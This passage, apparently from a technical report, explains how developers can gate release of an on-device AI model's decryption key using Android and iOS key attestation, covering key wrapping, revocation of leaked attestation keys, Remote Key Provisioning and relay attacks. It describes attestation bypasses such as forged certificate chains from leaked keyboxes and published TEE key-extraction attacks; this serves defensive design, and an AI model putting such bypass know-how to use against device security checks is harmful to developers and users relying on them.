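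Suppose a developer decides to investigate any phone with a count of ten or more. The threshold and the phones below are invented:

| Phone | The past 30 days | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | The owner installed the app once | 1 | Nothing unusual |
| F | The owner installed the app, reinstalled it three times to fix a problem, restored the phone from a backup and sold it to someone who installed the app again | 6 | Nothing unusual |
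| G | Someone attested a separate key for each of 60 modified copies of the app on other phones | 60 | Investigate |
| H | A thief installed the app once on a jailbroken phone and copied the model | 1 | Nothing unusual |

Phone F's count is high for innocent reasons. App Attest keys survive app updates, but not reinstalling the app, restoring from a backup or transferring the phone to someone else, so the app has to attest a new key after each of these. With a threshold of five, the developer would have suspected an honest owner. Phone G stands out. Phone H looks the same as phone E, because a thief who wants the model needs only one key.

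Even a sensible threshold will flag mostly honest people. If one in 10,000 of 5 million phones reaches a count of ten, a threshold of ten will flag 500 phones, of which only two or three may belong to brokers. Apple advises developers to learn what counts are normal for their app, look for sudden rises, and avoid blocking anyone on the metric alone.

A broker could keep the count low by using one key to sign for every copy. Apple recommends checking that no other user has registered the same public key, which forces the broker to make a new key for each account. An app without accounts can't make that check, so its developer would have to watch for a counter that rises unusually fast.

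The server also has to check Apple's signature on each receipt, confirm that the app and public key are the right ones, and reject the receipt if it is more than five minutes old on arrival. In Apple's example, the server must wait 30 days before using a receipt to update the count, and the receipt expires a month after that. A phone that keeps attesting new keys provides a new receipt each time, so the developer doesn't have to wait a month to notice a broker.

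BMI and A-SIT Plus both say that Apple's guidance on acceptable counts isn't clear enough, and that using the metric requires the developer's server to contact Apple, which could let Apple learn more about the app's users. A-SIT Plus leaves the metric out of its own attestation software but considers it reasonable for a critical service that faces a real risk of one phone producing hundreds of attestations. A model developer faces that risk if someone could profitably sell access to the model through a broker. The metric adds very little if the main worry is a single thief.

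## Releasing the model key to an attested device

After a phone passes the checks, the release server has to deliver the model only to that phone. The developer has to decide whether to restrict access to the model file or to its decryption key, and how to send the key so that no other device can use it.

### Refusing the file or refusing the key

A download gate sends the model file only to phones that pass attestation, for example through a link that soon expires. Google's gate on Gemini Nano seems to be a download gate, since unlocked phones couldn't download the model. A key gate lets any phone download the encrypted model but releases the model key only to phones that pass attestation.

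| | Download gate | Key gate |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The download service must check permission each time | Any public download service will do |
| One intercepted file | A working model | Useless without the model key |
| File stored on the phone | Usable, unless the app encrypts it separately | Encrypted |
| Offline use | Works once the file has arrived | Works if the app keeps an encrypted copy of the key |
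| Updates | The phone passes a new check, then downloads | The phone can download early and pass the check later |
| Worst leak | A copy of the model | A key that opens every copy of the file |

A download gate usually relies on TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, to protect the file in transit. That protection ends when the file reaches the phone, so a thief who copies it from the app's storage has a working model. With a key gate, the thief gets 2 GB of encrypted data and still needs the key.

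A key gate is also easier to run. Download services keep copies of popular files on servers near their users, which works best when everyone downloads the same file. Phones can download the encrypted model days before its release, so the release server only has to send keys. If 5 million phones requested keys on the same day, the server would receive an average of about 58 requests a second.

The weakness of a key gate is that anyone can archive the encrypted file and decrypt it if the key leaks, even a year later. A leaked key is also easier to share than the model itself, because 32 bytes fit in a forum post while the model needs a host for a large file.

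For a large model, a key gate is usually the better choice. The app should still request the key before downloading the model, unless the developer is sending the file out early. If 2% of 5 million phones fail the checks, downloading first would send 200 terabytes to phones that can't use it.

### Where the weak exchange fails

Let K be the model key, c the challenge, and PK the public half of the attested key. A simple key gate might work like this:

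1. App → server: a request for the model
2. Server → app: c
3. App → server: an attestation of PK that contains c
4. The server checks the attestation
5. Server → app: **K**

The exchange can fail at step 5 even if every check in step 4 is correct, because nothing in the step 5 message depends on PK. The server has established that some healthy phone holds the private half of PK, but it then sends K to whatever is at the other end of the connection, which may not be that phone.

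Suppose a thief makes the request from a laptop. The laptop receives c, gets a healthy phone to produce the attestation, and forwards it to the server, which accepts it and sends K to the laptop. TLS doesn't prevent this because it keeps outsiders from reading the connection, and the thief is one of the two parties to it. A later section covers this kind of relay.

### The strong exchange

The strong exchange has the same first four steps, except that the app makes an attested key that can decrypt. The end is different:

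5. Server → app: **Enc(PK, K)**, which is K encrypted with PK
6. The phone's secure hardware uses the private half of PK to recover K

The laptop now receives a message it can't decrypt, because the private half of PK can't leave the phone that made the attestation. The thief has to make that phone decrypt the message and then extract K from the phone. Encrypting one key with another like this is called key wrapping.

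The server must take PK from the attestation. If the app also sends PK in a separate field and the server uses that copy, a thief can send a genuine attestation with a public key made on the laptop. The exchange is then as weak as before, although the code still appears to encrypt K for an attested phone.

A server can make the same mistake if an attacker has added certificates to the end of a genuine chain, which Google warns about. The server might read the right attestation extension but then encrypt K to the public key in the last certificate. It should use the public key from the certificate whose extension it checked, and confirm that the key's listed purpose fits the wrapping method.

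Key wrapping ties decryption of K to the attested key, but it doesn't make the attestation more reliable. Someone with a leaked attestation key can certify a PK made on a laptop and decrypt the reply there. An attacker who has compromised a phone's operating system can also use it to decrypt K if the phone still passes the checks.

### Three ways to wrap the key on Android

Android offers three ways to do this, and they differ mainly in whether K ever appears in the phone's ordinary memory.

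**RSA decryption** is the simplest method. The app makes a 2048-bit RSA key pair in secure hardware with the purpose "decrypt". The server encrypts K with the public key, using OAEP padding, and sends the 256-byte result. The secure hardware decrypts it and returns K to the app as ordinary bytes.

With SHA-256, OAEP can encrypt at most 256 − 2 × 32 − 2 = 190 bytes. K takes up 32 of them, so the server can also include the model's version and a hash of the file. Anyone can encrypt a message to a public key, so the app needs the TLS connection or a signature to verify that the message came from the server.

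OAEP uses a hash function in two places, and the phone can't recover K unless the server uses the same function as the phone in each. A server library may use SHA-256 for both. According to Android Developers' *KeyGenParameterSpec.Builder*, Android uses SHA-1 by default in one of them, a step called MGF1, and apps couldn't choose another function before Android 15. SHA-1 is too weak for signatures, but its known flaws don't matter in MGF1.

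**Elliptic-curve key agreement** lets the phone and server compute the same secret without sending it. The phone has a private number a and a public key A = aG, where G is a fixed point on the curve. The server picks a new private number e for this message and computes E = eG. Both sides can then calculate

S = eA = aE

They derive a wrapping key W from S and the two public keys. The server sends E along with K encrypted under W, about 125 bytes in total. In the example in Android Developers' *KeyGenParameterSpec*, the secure hardware computes S and returns it to the app, which derives W and decrypts the message. S, W and K would therefore all be in the app's memory.

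**Secure import** keeps K out of that memory. The phone makes an RSA key pair whose purpose is to unwrap other keys, and attests it. Android Developers' *WrappedKeyEntry* specifies the reply, which the server builds as follows:

1. It picks a random 256-bit transport key, T.
2. It writes a description of what the phone may do with K, such as decrypting but not encrypting.
3. It encrypts K under T with AES-GCM, a method that also detects changes, and has the method cover the description too.
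4. It encrypts T with the phone's public key and sends everything to the app.

The app passes the message to KeyMint, which recovers T and then K. If anyone has altered the description, the import fails. The app can use K through KeyMint but never receives it. According to the Android Open Source Project, KeyMint gives Android an encrypted version of K to store, which Android can't read.

| Method | Available from | Does K appear in ordinary memory? |
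|---|---|---|
| RSA decryption | Android 7, with attestation | Yes, each time the app unwraps it |
| Key agreement | Android 12 | Yes, along with the shared secret |
| Secure import | Android 9, on some phones | No |

*New Keystore features keep your slice of Android Pie a little safer* (Young, Willden and Salim, 2018) introduced Google's secure import feature and reported that Google Pay used it on the Pixel 3. Secure import suits payments well because a payment key only has to process short messages, whereas a model key has to decrypt gigabytes of data.

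### How well these work on real phones

The best evidence on reliability favours RSA over key agreement. In *DroidCCT*'s data, collected from about 600 million devices in spring 2024, key agreement failed in 31% of attempts, while RSA decryption with OAEP failed in about 0.003%. Many phones on Android 12 and 13 rejected key agreement as an "incompatible purpose", although those versions are supposed to support it. The RSA tests used 1024-bit keys, so the failure rate for 2048-bit keys may differ, but probably not by enough to change the choice.

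StrongBox is less dependable for this job. On 294 devices with the same Qualcomm chipset, about half of the RSA decryptions failed. The test sends roughly half of its operations to StrongBox on devices that have it, so nearly every StrongBox attempt on those 294 devices probably failed.

In the sample, StrongBox was present on only 8.7% of the phones with the most memory, 7.2% of the middle group and 0.2% of the cheapest. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) cites a much higher estimate, that 45% of Android devices had some form of secure chip in 2023, though some of those chips may not be available to apps as StrongBox. On either figure, a gate that wraps keys only for StrongBox would exclude most Android phones.

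On a Pixel 8, Blessing and colleagues found that generating a 2048-bit RSA key pair took 1.9 seconds in the TEE and 9.2 seconds in StrongBox, while encrypting a 256-bit key took about a hundredth of a second in either. They didn't time decryption, which takes more computation than encryption with RSA, but an app only has to do it once each time it loads the model. The app can generate the key pair in the background before the user needs the model.

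Few developers have experience with key attestation. Blessing and colleagues looked at how 116,555 apps used Android's key store and estimated that the apps requested attestation for about 1% of their keys.

### Decrypting the whole model in secure hardware

With secure import, every byte of the model has to pass through KeyMint, since K can't come out. Blessing and colleagues timed AES-GCM encryption on two phones, and AES-GCM does nearly the same work when it decrypts. The 2 GB times below are estimates that multiply their results for 1 MiB (about a million bytes):

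| Where the work happens | Pixel 8, 1 MiB | Pixel 8, 2 GB | Galaxy S24, 1 MiB | Galaxy S24, 2 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 0.02 s | 38 seconds | not reported | not reported |
| TEE | 0.42 s | 13 minutes | 0.06 s | 2 minutes |
| StrongBox | 15.43 s | 8 hours | 26.39 s | 14 hours |

The Pixel 8's TEE took almost twice as long per MiB when given 16 MiB at once, so the 13-minute estimate may be too low. Blessing and colleagues attribute StrongBox's slowness to the overhead of sending data between the main and secure processors.

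An app could decrypt the model once and save it, but that leaves a usable copy in storage. Otherwise, the user has to wait for decryption every time the app loads the model. Two minutes is too long for most features, and eight hours is too long for any of them.

The Pixel 8's TEE processed 10 MiB in about six seconds, which is tolerable for a small model that the app loads once a day.

Even then, secure import protects K better than it protects the model. KeyMint returns the decrypted weights to the app, so an attacker who controls the operating system can copy them from memory or use KeyMint to decrypt the file again. The attacker can't post K online for others to use and has to share the whole model instead, which is a modest gain given the long wait.

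Android has a faster arrangement for its own storage encryption. The Android Open Source Project's *Hardware-wrapped keys* describes hardware that accepts wrapped storage keys, so the raw keys never have to be in system memory. Apps have no comparable way to decrypt a model file. Such a method wouldn't hide the weights anyway, because software that reads an encrypted disk receives the decrypted contents.

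For a large model, the practical choice is to decrypt K with RSA in the TEE, then decrypt the model in ordinary software. K will be in the app's memory for a short time and the weights for much longer, and protecting them there is a separate problem.

### Why phones share a model key

So far K has been a single key for everyone. The developer could instead encrypt the model separately for each phone, so that a key from one phone would open only that phone's file. For a 2 GB model and 5 million phones, the two approaches compare as follows:

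- **One shared key:** one 2 GB file, plus a 256-byte wrapped key per phone. The wrapped keys come to 256 × 5,000,000 bytes = 1.28 GB.
- **A separately encrypted model for each phone:** 2 GB × 5,000,000 = 10 million GB, or 10 petabytes.

The phones download 10 petabytes in total whether the model is encrypted with one shared key or separately for each phone. With a shared key, they all download the same file, so the download service can serve it from copies near the users. Separate encryption makes every file different, so a copy stored for one phone can't be served to another.

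The developer wouldn't have to store all 10 petabytes, because a server could encrypt each file while sending it. If each processor core encrypts 1 GB per second, the encryption would take 10 million core-seconds, or under three hours on 1,000 cores. A rich developer could afford that, but would lose most of the convenience of a key gate.

Using a separate key for each phone would also add less protection than it might seem to. If the phones share a key, one leak opens every copy of the encrypted file, including copies on phones that the server refused. With separate keys, a thief has to distribute the decrypted model instead. But the weights are the same on every phone, so one decrypted copy is enough for everyone.

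As a compromise, the developer can divide the phones into groups, each with its own key. With 100 groups of 50,000 phones, the developer stores 100 encrypted files, or 200 GB. If a key appears online, the developer knows which group it came from and can refuse further requests from that group until it has investigated them. This narrows the search but doesn't identify the thief, and a careful thief would share the weights rather than the key. A single shared key is good enough for most developers.

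### Offline use and expiry

An app that works offline can't request K from the server every time it starts. It should save the server's wrapped key rather than K itself, and have the secure hardware unwrap it each time the app loads the model. If someone copies the app's files to another device, that device can't unwrap the key. A factory reset deletes the attested key, so the phone then needs a new attestation and a new wrapped key from the server.

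This convenience means that the server has no control over the wrapped key once it is on the phone. Unlocking the bootloader makes the attested key unusable, but the key still works if the owner stops paying or finds a new flaw in Android.

Android lets an app set an expiry date on a key, and the attestation includes that date, so the server can refuse a key that has no expiry date. But according to Google's guide to the key store, secure hardware usually doesn't enforce the date because it has no reliable clock. Android enforces it instead, so an attacker who controls Android can ignore the date or set the clock back.

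A limit on the number of uses doesn't depend on a clock. From Android 12, an app can create a key that the key store deletes after a set number of operations. According to Android Developers, some secure hardware can enforce only a limit of one, and some can't enforce any limit, so software enforces it instead. A single-use key would force the app to contact the server every time it loads the model, which rules out offline use. A modified app can also unwrap K once and keep it.

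A softer option is a lease, under which the app deletes its wrapped key after, say, 30 days unless it passes a new attestation, with a new challenge and preferably a new attested key. If renewals from 5 million phones were spread evenly, they would come to about two a second. A phone offline for six weeks would lose access to the model until it reconnects, so the developer might allow a longer lease for an app that people use while travelling.

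Leases let the developer end a subscription or withdraw a faulty model for people who run the genuine app. A-SIT Plus also suggests using repeated attestation to make people update an app. Leases don't stop a thief who has already copied K, because a copied key doesn't expire.

### A new key for each model version

Each new version of the model should have its own key, and each phone should have to pass a fresh attestation to get it. Then a thief who has the key to version 6 can't use it to open version 7. A phone that no longer passes the checks, or whose attestation key Google has revoked, doesn't get the new key.

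Several shortcuts undo this. Suppose that the key to version 6 has leaked:

| What the developer does | What someone with the old key can get |
|---|---|
| Sends version 7 with a new key after a fresh attestation | Version 6 only |
| Encrypts the new key under the old one, to spare phones an attestation | Version 7 |
| Sends version 7 as a small patch encrypted under the old key | Version 7, by applying the patch to version 6 |
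| Encrypts version 6 again with a new key | Version 6, from any old copy of the encrypted file |

Patches are worth keeping because they can make a 2 GB update much smaller, but the developer has to encrypt them under the new key. Encrypting the same weights again adds very little protection, because old copies of the file remain on phones, in backups and possibly on other people's servers.

Rotating the key can't protect version 6 once its key has leaked, because the old key still decrypts the old file, whatever updates the developer sends to legitimate users' phones. If version 7 is only a light adjustment of version 6, the thief already has most of its value. An emergency key change after a suspected leak is therefore unlikely to help much unless the developer has a substantially better model ready to release with the new key.

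### Offline Model Guard and related designs

*MLCapsule* (2018) proposed releasing models this way well before Google put a gate on Gemini Nano. The user runs the provider's program inside secure hardware, which outputs a public key and an attestation. The provider then encrypts the secret parts of the model to that key. This is the strong exchange, except that the hardware also runs the model, so the decrypted weights stay inside it. The design used SGX, an Intel computer technology that phones don't have.

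Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Model Guard*, brought the idea to the Arm processors that phones use. Their system runs the model in an enclave, a program that the hardware isolates from the rest of the phone, including the operating system. It has three phases:

1. **Preparation.** The phone loads the enclave and measures it by hashing its starting memory. The developer receives an attestation with that hash and the enclave's public key. The developer then encrypts the model for this particular enclave and sends it, and the enclave saves the encrypted model in ordinary storage.
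2. **Initialisation.** The developer sends the decryption key to the enclave, or withholds it if the user's licence has expired.
3. **Operation.** The enclave answers requests offline, and the operating system never gets access to the decrypted model.

The derived key also depends on a random value for each version of the model, so a user can't go back to an old version once the developer stops sending its key. Expiry is much more effective here than on an ordinary Android phone, because the user never has K or the weights to keep. The protection assumes that the enclave is sound and that the attacker doesn't tamper with the hardware physically.

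Bayerl and colleagues tested the system with a model that recognises ten spoken words. It processed 100 one-second recordings in 387 milliseconds, against 379 without protection, and accuracy stayed at 75%. The slowdown was tiny, but the model was only 49 kB, and a 2 GB model is about 40,000 times larger. The system also keeps the enclave's memory locked between requests, which has no noticeable effect at 49 kB but would take up a large part of a phone's memory at 2 GB.

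The model's small size also explains why encrypting it separately for each enclave seemed reasonable. The encrypted copies for 5 million phones would take up 245 GB, whereas copies of a 2 GB model would take up 10 petabytes.

Access to the hardware was a bigger obstacle. Most phone makers don't let outside developers set up the isolation that Bayerl and colleagues needed, so the team used a development board. App developers still have this problem. Android will attest a key for any app, but that attestation doesn't give the app an enclave in which to run a large model.

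Later work relies on newer processor features. *GuaranTEE* (2024) uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which creates isolated areas called realms, to attest and protect models on devices outside the data centre. Running a model in a realm took 1.7 times as many instructions as in an ordinary virtual machine. That overhead would be acceptable for many valuable models, but the researchers measured it on Arm's simulator and concluded that CCA itself might need changes.

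## Leaked attestation keys and revocation

A server can trust an Android attestation only if the key that signed it never leaves the phone's secure hardware. Someone who copies the key out can sign any description of a phone they like. The owner of phone B, which the server refused in the earlier example, could use a copied key to sign a new certificate that describes a locked phone with the latest security update and includes the genuine app's details and the server's challenge. The certificate chain would still end at Google's root, because Google issued the certificates further up the chain.

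The server relies mainly on Google's status list to learn that an attestation key has leaked. Checking the signatures more carefully won't reveal the leak, because the signatures are valid. Encrypting the model key to the attested key doesn't help either, for the reason given earlier.

### Why phones share attestation keys

*Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a "batch attestation key" from Google at the factory on each phone. Every phone in a batch has the same key.

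Phones in a batch share an attestation key to protect their users' privacy. An app sends the whole certificate chain to its server, including the serial number of the attestation key's certificate. If each phone had its own permanent attestation key, that number would identify the phone. Two companies could compare records and discover that they had the same customer, even if the customer had used different names and reset the phone in between. If thousands of phones share the key, the number identifies only the batch.

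A leaked attestation key does much more harm when many devices share it. Suppose 100,000 phones have the same key and someone extracts it from one of them. If Google revokes the key, the other 99,999 phones fail the check too, although their owners did nothing wrong. If Google doesn't revoke it, anyone with a copy can keep forging attestations.

### How the keys get out

Manufacturers traditionally received attestation keys in a file called a keybox, which holds the private keys and their certificates. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that a keybox on a phone isn't necessarily a security problem, because many manufacturers encrypt the file so that only that phone's secure hardware can open it.

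Attestation keys can leak from unencrypted keyboxes, the files that hold them. Android's reference code and chip makers' test tools often have a development mode that accepts unencrypted keys. If a manufacturer or supplier uses this mode for phones that go on sale, anyone who can read the keybox can copy its keys. Google forbids this but can't fully automate the check, so it relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances.

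Attestation keys also leak through firmware packages, the files manufacturers use to install or update a phone's software. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes manufacturers publishing the keys needed to unpack a keybox from such a package, along with the tools to install it, so attackers can get the keybox without breaking into a phone.

The hardest way to get a key is to exploit a flaw in the secure hardware. This takes far more skill than copying a file, but it can work even if the manufacturer handled its keyboxes properly.

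### Two attacks on secure hardware

Research on Qualcomm and Samsung phones, published in 2019 and 2022, gives examples of such flaws. Both attacks recovered apps' keys rather than attestation keys, and the manufacturers have fixed the flaws.

Ryan (2019), in *Hardware-Backed Heist*, attacked the TEE of a Nexus 5X, a phone with a Qualcomm chip. The TEE and Android share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Ryan took control of Android, repeatedly interrupted the TEE while it signed messages, and observed which parts of the cache the TEE had used. This revealed a few bits of k, the secret random number used to create each ECDSA signature.

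Ryan's attack used partial knowledge of many values of k to narrow down the private key, so it didn't need the phone to use the same k twice. The phone produced 12,000 signatures in 14 hours, and 102 of them gave usable information. Recovering the full 256-bit key then took about another half hour of computing.

According to Qualcomm, the flaw affected 35 chipsets. Ryan reported it in March 2018, and Qualcomm notified phone makers of a fix that October, six months before publication. Ryan had tailored the attack to one software version on one phone, so attacking another model would have taken more work. The Nexus 5X didn't have a factory attestation key to steal. But a TEE that leaks information whenever it signs could expose any key it signs with, including an attestation key.

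In *Trust Dies in Darkness*, Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool reverse-engineered the key-handling software from 26 Samsung Galaxy firmware versions released between 2018 and 2021. The software encrypts each app's key inside the TEE and gives Android the encrypted key to store. The encryption method, AES-GCM, combines the app's key with a stream of bits that should be different every time. On the Galaxy S9, an attacker who controlled Android could make the TEE use the same stream twice.

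Let S be the stream, K₁ the secret key and K₂ a key that the attacker already knows. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and cancels out anything that appears twice. The TEE produces

B₁ = S ⊕ K₁  and  B₂ = S ⊕ K₂

The attacker has B₁, B₂ and K₂, so they can calculate

B₁ ⊕ B₂ ⊕ K₂ = K₁

On the S10, S20 and S21, Samsung had added a random value that prevented this. But the attacker could still get the TEE to use an older storage format without the random value. The attacks affected about 100 million phones. Samsung released patches in August and October 2021.

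The Samsung research is directly relevant to a model gate because the team also attacked secure import, the Android feature that delivers a server's key without exposing it to the operating system. On an S10 and an S21, they made the phone store its unwrapping key in the weak format and recovered the private half, which let them decrypt the key that the server sent. The attestation remained valid because the phone had made the unwrapping key in its TEE. An attestation has no field for the storage format, so a server couldn't have detected the weak one. After Samsung released its patches, a server could at least have refused phones with older patch levels.

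### Replacing the certificate chain

Most people who use a leaked attestation key don't extract it themselves. They use a tool such as TrickyStore, which runs on a rooted phone. When an app requests an attestation, the tool intercepts the request and returns a certificate chain signed with the leaked key, in which the phone appears locked and unmodified. The app then forwards the chain to its server as usual.

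The September 2024 workaround for Gemini Nano relied on a forged attestation of this kind.

An app can check a phone for traces of rooting tools. Guardsquare points out that this is less effective if someone builds the tools' function into a modified version of Android, which doesn't need separate tools. A release server can't inspect the phone in either case, because it receives only the certificate chain.

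A-SIT Plus argues that leaked keys do little harm to most services. A criminal who wants to defraud thousands of bank customers would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and a way to use them with every victim's app, so phishing is usually cheaper. The main exceptions are services that use attestation as a gate, such as a release server. A model thief needs only one working key for a few seconds, and can avoid attention by using it only once.

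### The status list

Google publishes the status list at a single public web address. The list replaced an older system in which each certificate contained the address of a revocation list. Barnes and Willden explain that new certificates no longer include this address. General-purpose certificate software that looks for the address will find nothing to check, so the developer has to add a separate check against the status list.

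Each entry describes one certificate:

| Part of the entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Serial number | The certificate's number, in lowercase hexadecimal |
| Status | REVOKED, which is permanent, or SUSPENDED, which is temporary |
| Reason (optional) | For example, KEY_COMPROMISE or SOFTWARE_FLAW |
| Expiry date (optional) | The date on which the certificate expires |
| Comment (optional) | A short note, such as "Key stored on unsecure system" |

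The list contains only certificates with a problem, so any certificate not on it has the normal status. Google's format doesn't allow capital letters or leading zeros in serial numbers. If the server's software writes the number 2c8c as "2C8C" or "02c8c", the lookup won't match the entry, and the server will accept the revoked certificate without reporting an error.

Google can remove a revoked certificate from its revocation list once the certificate has expired, assuming that servers will reject it anyway. A server that ignores expiry dates could then start accepting the leaked key again.

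A release server should refuse both revoked and suspended certificates, because a model key can't be taken back once it is released. A suspension may be due to a software fault rather than a theft, but the developer can let the phone try again once Google lifts the suspension.

Refusing a revoked batch key also blocks honest owners whose phones share it. The release server can't make an exception for them, because a forged attestation can copy every detail of a genuine one. They will see an error on a phone that worked the day before, and restarting it or relocking the bootloader won't help.

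Leaked keys are always eligible for revocation, but Google usually delays revoking them if the affected phones can securely receive new keys. It also considers how many phones the revocation would affect. Presumably a key on millions of phones takes longer to revoke than one on a few thousand, which would make it more useful to a thief.

Google documents the revocation list's format but not its length. Since the list is public, a developer can count the entries and save dated copies. A jump in new entries would then help explain a sudden rise in refusals.

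### How long a leaked key lasts

Google says it typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. It finds leaks by analysing attestations in use, watching social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from researchers.

Community reports collected by A-SIT Plus suggest that unencrypted keyboxes often last "days to a couple of weeks" after they start to circulate widely. Some sellers advertise keyboxes that last months or years, but A-SIT Plus doubts these claims and considers many of the offers scams.

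The security company Licel implies a much longer period. In *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (August 2026), it claims to see keyboxes in malicious use "two months earlier on average", apparently meaning before Google revokes them. Licel doesn't give the number of keyboxes, the range or the method behind this average. It sells early warnings about leaked keys, so it has a commercial interest in making Google's list look slow.

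The estimates may not conflict, because they seem to have different starting points. Suppose a criminal group gets a keybox on 1 March and uses it quietly. Someone shares it publicly on 25 April, Google discovers it on 27 April, and Google revokes it on 1 May. The keybox lasts four days after discovery and six days after the public leak, but Licel could have seen it in use two months before revocation.

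A model developer should worry most about the longest of these periods, because a careful thief has good reason to use a key that few people know about. A hobbyist who wants Call Notes back will probably use a key that is already public, which Google is likely to find soon.

### A leak, day by day

The dates in this example are assumptions. The release server downloads the status list once a day.

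| Day | What happens | Can a forger get the model key? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone copies a batch attestation key from a firmware package | Yes |
| 5 | A thief forges an attestation, and the server releases the key to version 6 of the model | Yes |
| 12 | Google adds the certificate to the status list | Yes, because the server still has yesterday's list |
| 13 | The server downloads the new list | No |
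| 30 | The developer releases version 7 with a new model key | No, unless the thief has another leaked attestation key |

Revocation stops the forger's requests from day 13, but it doesn't affect the model key that the server released on day 5. The thief can still decrypt version 6 and share it.

If the developer records the serial numbers in each chain, the server can search for earlier requests that used the revoked certificate. Some of these will have come from legitimate phones in the same batch. But if the batch normally produces 20 requests a week and there were 400 between day 0 and day 13, the developer has good reason to think that the model key has leaked and can bring version 7 forward.

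The server's own delay matters less than Google's, provided that it is short. Suppose that, on average, one thief a week uses the leaked attestation key to get the model:

| Situation | Days the key works | Expected thefts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google lists it on day 12, and the server refreshes hourly | 12 | 1.7 | 82% |
| Google lists it on day 12, and the server refreshes daily | 13 | 1.9 | 84% |
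| Google lists it on day 12, and the server relies on a check for up to 30 days | Up to 42 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Google lists it on day 60, and the server refreshes daily | 61 | 8.7 | 99.98% |

Refreshing the revocation list every hour instead of every day makes almost no difference here, but relying on old checks for a month makes the leak much worse. Google sends a caching time with each download, and the server should follow it.

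Chan's *Store certificate revocation status locally* describes an Android change that lets a phone verify another device's attestation without an internet connection. Under one of its rules, the phone can skip the revocation check if every certificate passed one in the past 30 days. That is a reasonable compromise for an offline phone, but a release server is always online and doesn't need it.

### How Remote Key Provisioning works

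Revocation limits the damage after a leak. Remote Key Provisioning (RKP) prevents one common kind of leak by removing attestation keys from the factory. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, and Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* describe the process:

1. **In the factory,** the phone derives a key pair from a secret that is unique to its hardware. The manufacturer reads out the public key and uploads it to Google. The private key stays in the phone.
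2. **When the phone first goes online,** its secure hardware makes a supply of new attestation keys.
3. **The phone asks Google to certify them.** Google sends a challenge, and the secure hardware signs a request that contains the challenge and the new public keys. Google can trace this signature back to the public key from the factory.
4. **Google checks the request.** It can refuse a phone that runs software known to be compromised. Otherwise, it issues short-lived certificates for the new keys.
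5. **When an app requests an attestation,** Android assigns it one of these keys. Different apps get different keys.
6. **The phone repeats steps 2 to 4** when the certificates expire or the supply runs low.

In 2022, Bires expected the certificates to last up to two months, compared with 14 days now.

RKP protects privacy without sharing keys between phones. Two companies can't match a customer by comparing certificates, because their apps receive different ones, and the certificates change regularly. Google also splits the work between servers, and the server that identifies the phone in step 4 doesn't have access to the attestation keys. According to Bires, this prevents Google from linking an attestation to the phone that made it.

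On newer phones, each stage of startup derives a key for the next stage, starting from the hardware secret, and the last of these keys signs the request in step 3. Google receives the whole chain of public keys, which gives it evidence about the software the phone started.

Under RKP, the factory no longer has to keep attestation keys secret, but it must upload the right public keys. If someone at a factory added a public key from their own computer, they might be able to get Google to certify attestation keys that were never in a phone. Manufacturers can sign the public keys themselves instead of uploading them, but they must first pass a security audit. In a later phase of RKP, the chip maker will also certify each public key, so that Google doesn't have to rely on the phone's manufacturer alone.

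### Which phones use RKP

RKP arrived with Android 12 as an option, but sources disagree about when it became compulsory. Bires announced that Android 13 would require it, A-SIT Plus says the requirement began with Android 15, and Google's current documentation describes it as optional in Android 15. According to Google, phones that launch with Android 16 support only RKP.

Whether a phone uses RKP depends on the Android version it launched with, so the current version listed in its attestation is a poor guide. A phone that launched with Android 11 may have received several updates and still rely on a factory key.

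The root certificate is a better guide to whether a phone uses RKP, because RKP phones now use only the new ECDSA root and phones with factory keys use only the old RSA root. A developer's server can measure how many of its users have RKP by counting how many of the chains it receives end in each root.

### What RKP ends and what it leaves

RKP eliminates the keybox, which a manufacturer could leave in a firmware package or a supplier could lose. Google can revoke one phone's keys without affecting the rest of a batch. It can also stop issuing certificates to a phone with a known flaw and resume after the owner installs a fix, whereas a phone with a revoked factory key may never recover.

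A flaw in the secure hardware can still expose an attestation key. A thief could use the key for two weeks at most before its certificate expired, but that is long enough to request a model. If the flaw also exposed the phone's underlying secret, the thief could presumably keep requesting new certificates until Google noticed and blocked the phone.

RKP also can't help if a flaw causes the phone's secure hardware to sign a false boot state, or if an attacker passes on a genuine attestation from another phone. According to Guardsquare, one tool for making an unlocked phone appear locked already supports several phone models that use RKP. The next section covers both problems.

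### Requiring RKP for a model

A developer can require RKP by accepting only chains that end at the new ECDSA root. A forger with a leaked factory key can write anything in the lowest certificate but can't make it chain to that root. Developers can do this only with direct key attestation, not with Play Integrity.

The requirement also excludes every honest owner whose phone has a factory key. A-SIT Plus considers the requirement reasonable for services that need high assurance, but disagrees that all factory keys are likely to leak. Many manufacturers encrypted their keyboxes properly, and stealing keys from their phones would be expensive.

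That is a fair defence of those phones, but it matters less for a gate that accepts every brand. Instead of attacking a well-made phone, a thief can use a leaked key from the most careless manufacturer and write any brand and phone model in the attestation. As long as the server accepts the old root, the AI model is only as safe as the worst-protected factory key that Google hasn't yet revoked.

Developers who can't exclude older phones can have the server give the model key to RKP phones immediately but make phones with factory keys wait two weeks, then check the status list again before releasing the key. In the earlier example, a thief who sent a forged attestation on day 5 would fail the second check on day 19, a week after Google listed the certificate. The delay would stop many people who rely on publicly traded keys, but not a thief whose key stays secret for two months. Honest owners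 of older phones would still get the model, but two weeks later.

Requiring RKP excludes phones that still use the old root, and how many users this affects depends heavily on the model. A bank has to serve customers with eight-year-old phones, but a 2 GB language model needs a lot of memory and a fast processor, so most phones that can run it are probably fairly new. If such a model is valuable, the developer should count how many of the suitable phones still use the old root and require RKP if the number is small. Restricting a small model that also runs on old phones is harder to justify, so the developer should probably accept both roots and check the status list every day.

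## Relayed attestations and phones that misreport their state

An attestation shows that some healthy phone made a key and answered the server's challenge, but not that the same phone is asking for the model. The challenge keeps an attacker from reusing an old attestation, but an attacker who receives a new challenge on a laptop can forward it to a healthy phone and send back the phone's answer. This works even if no attestation key has leaked, so revocation and RKP don't prevent it.

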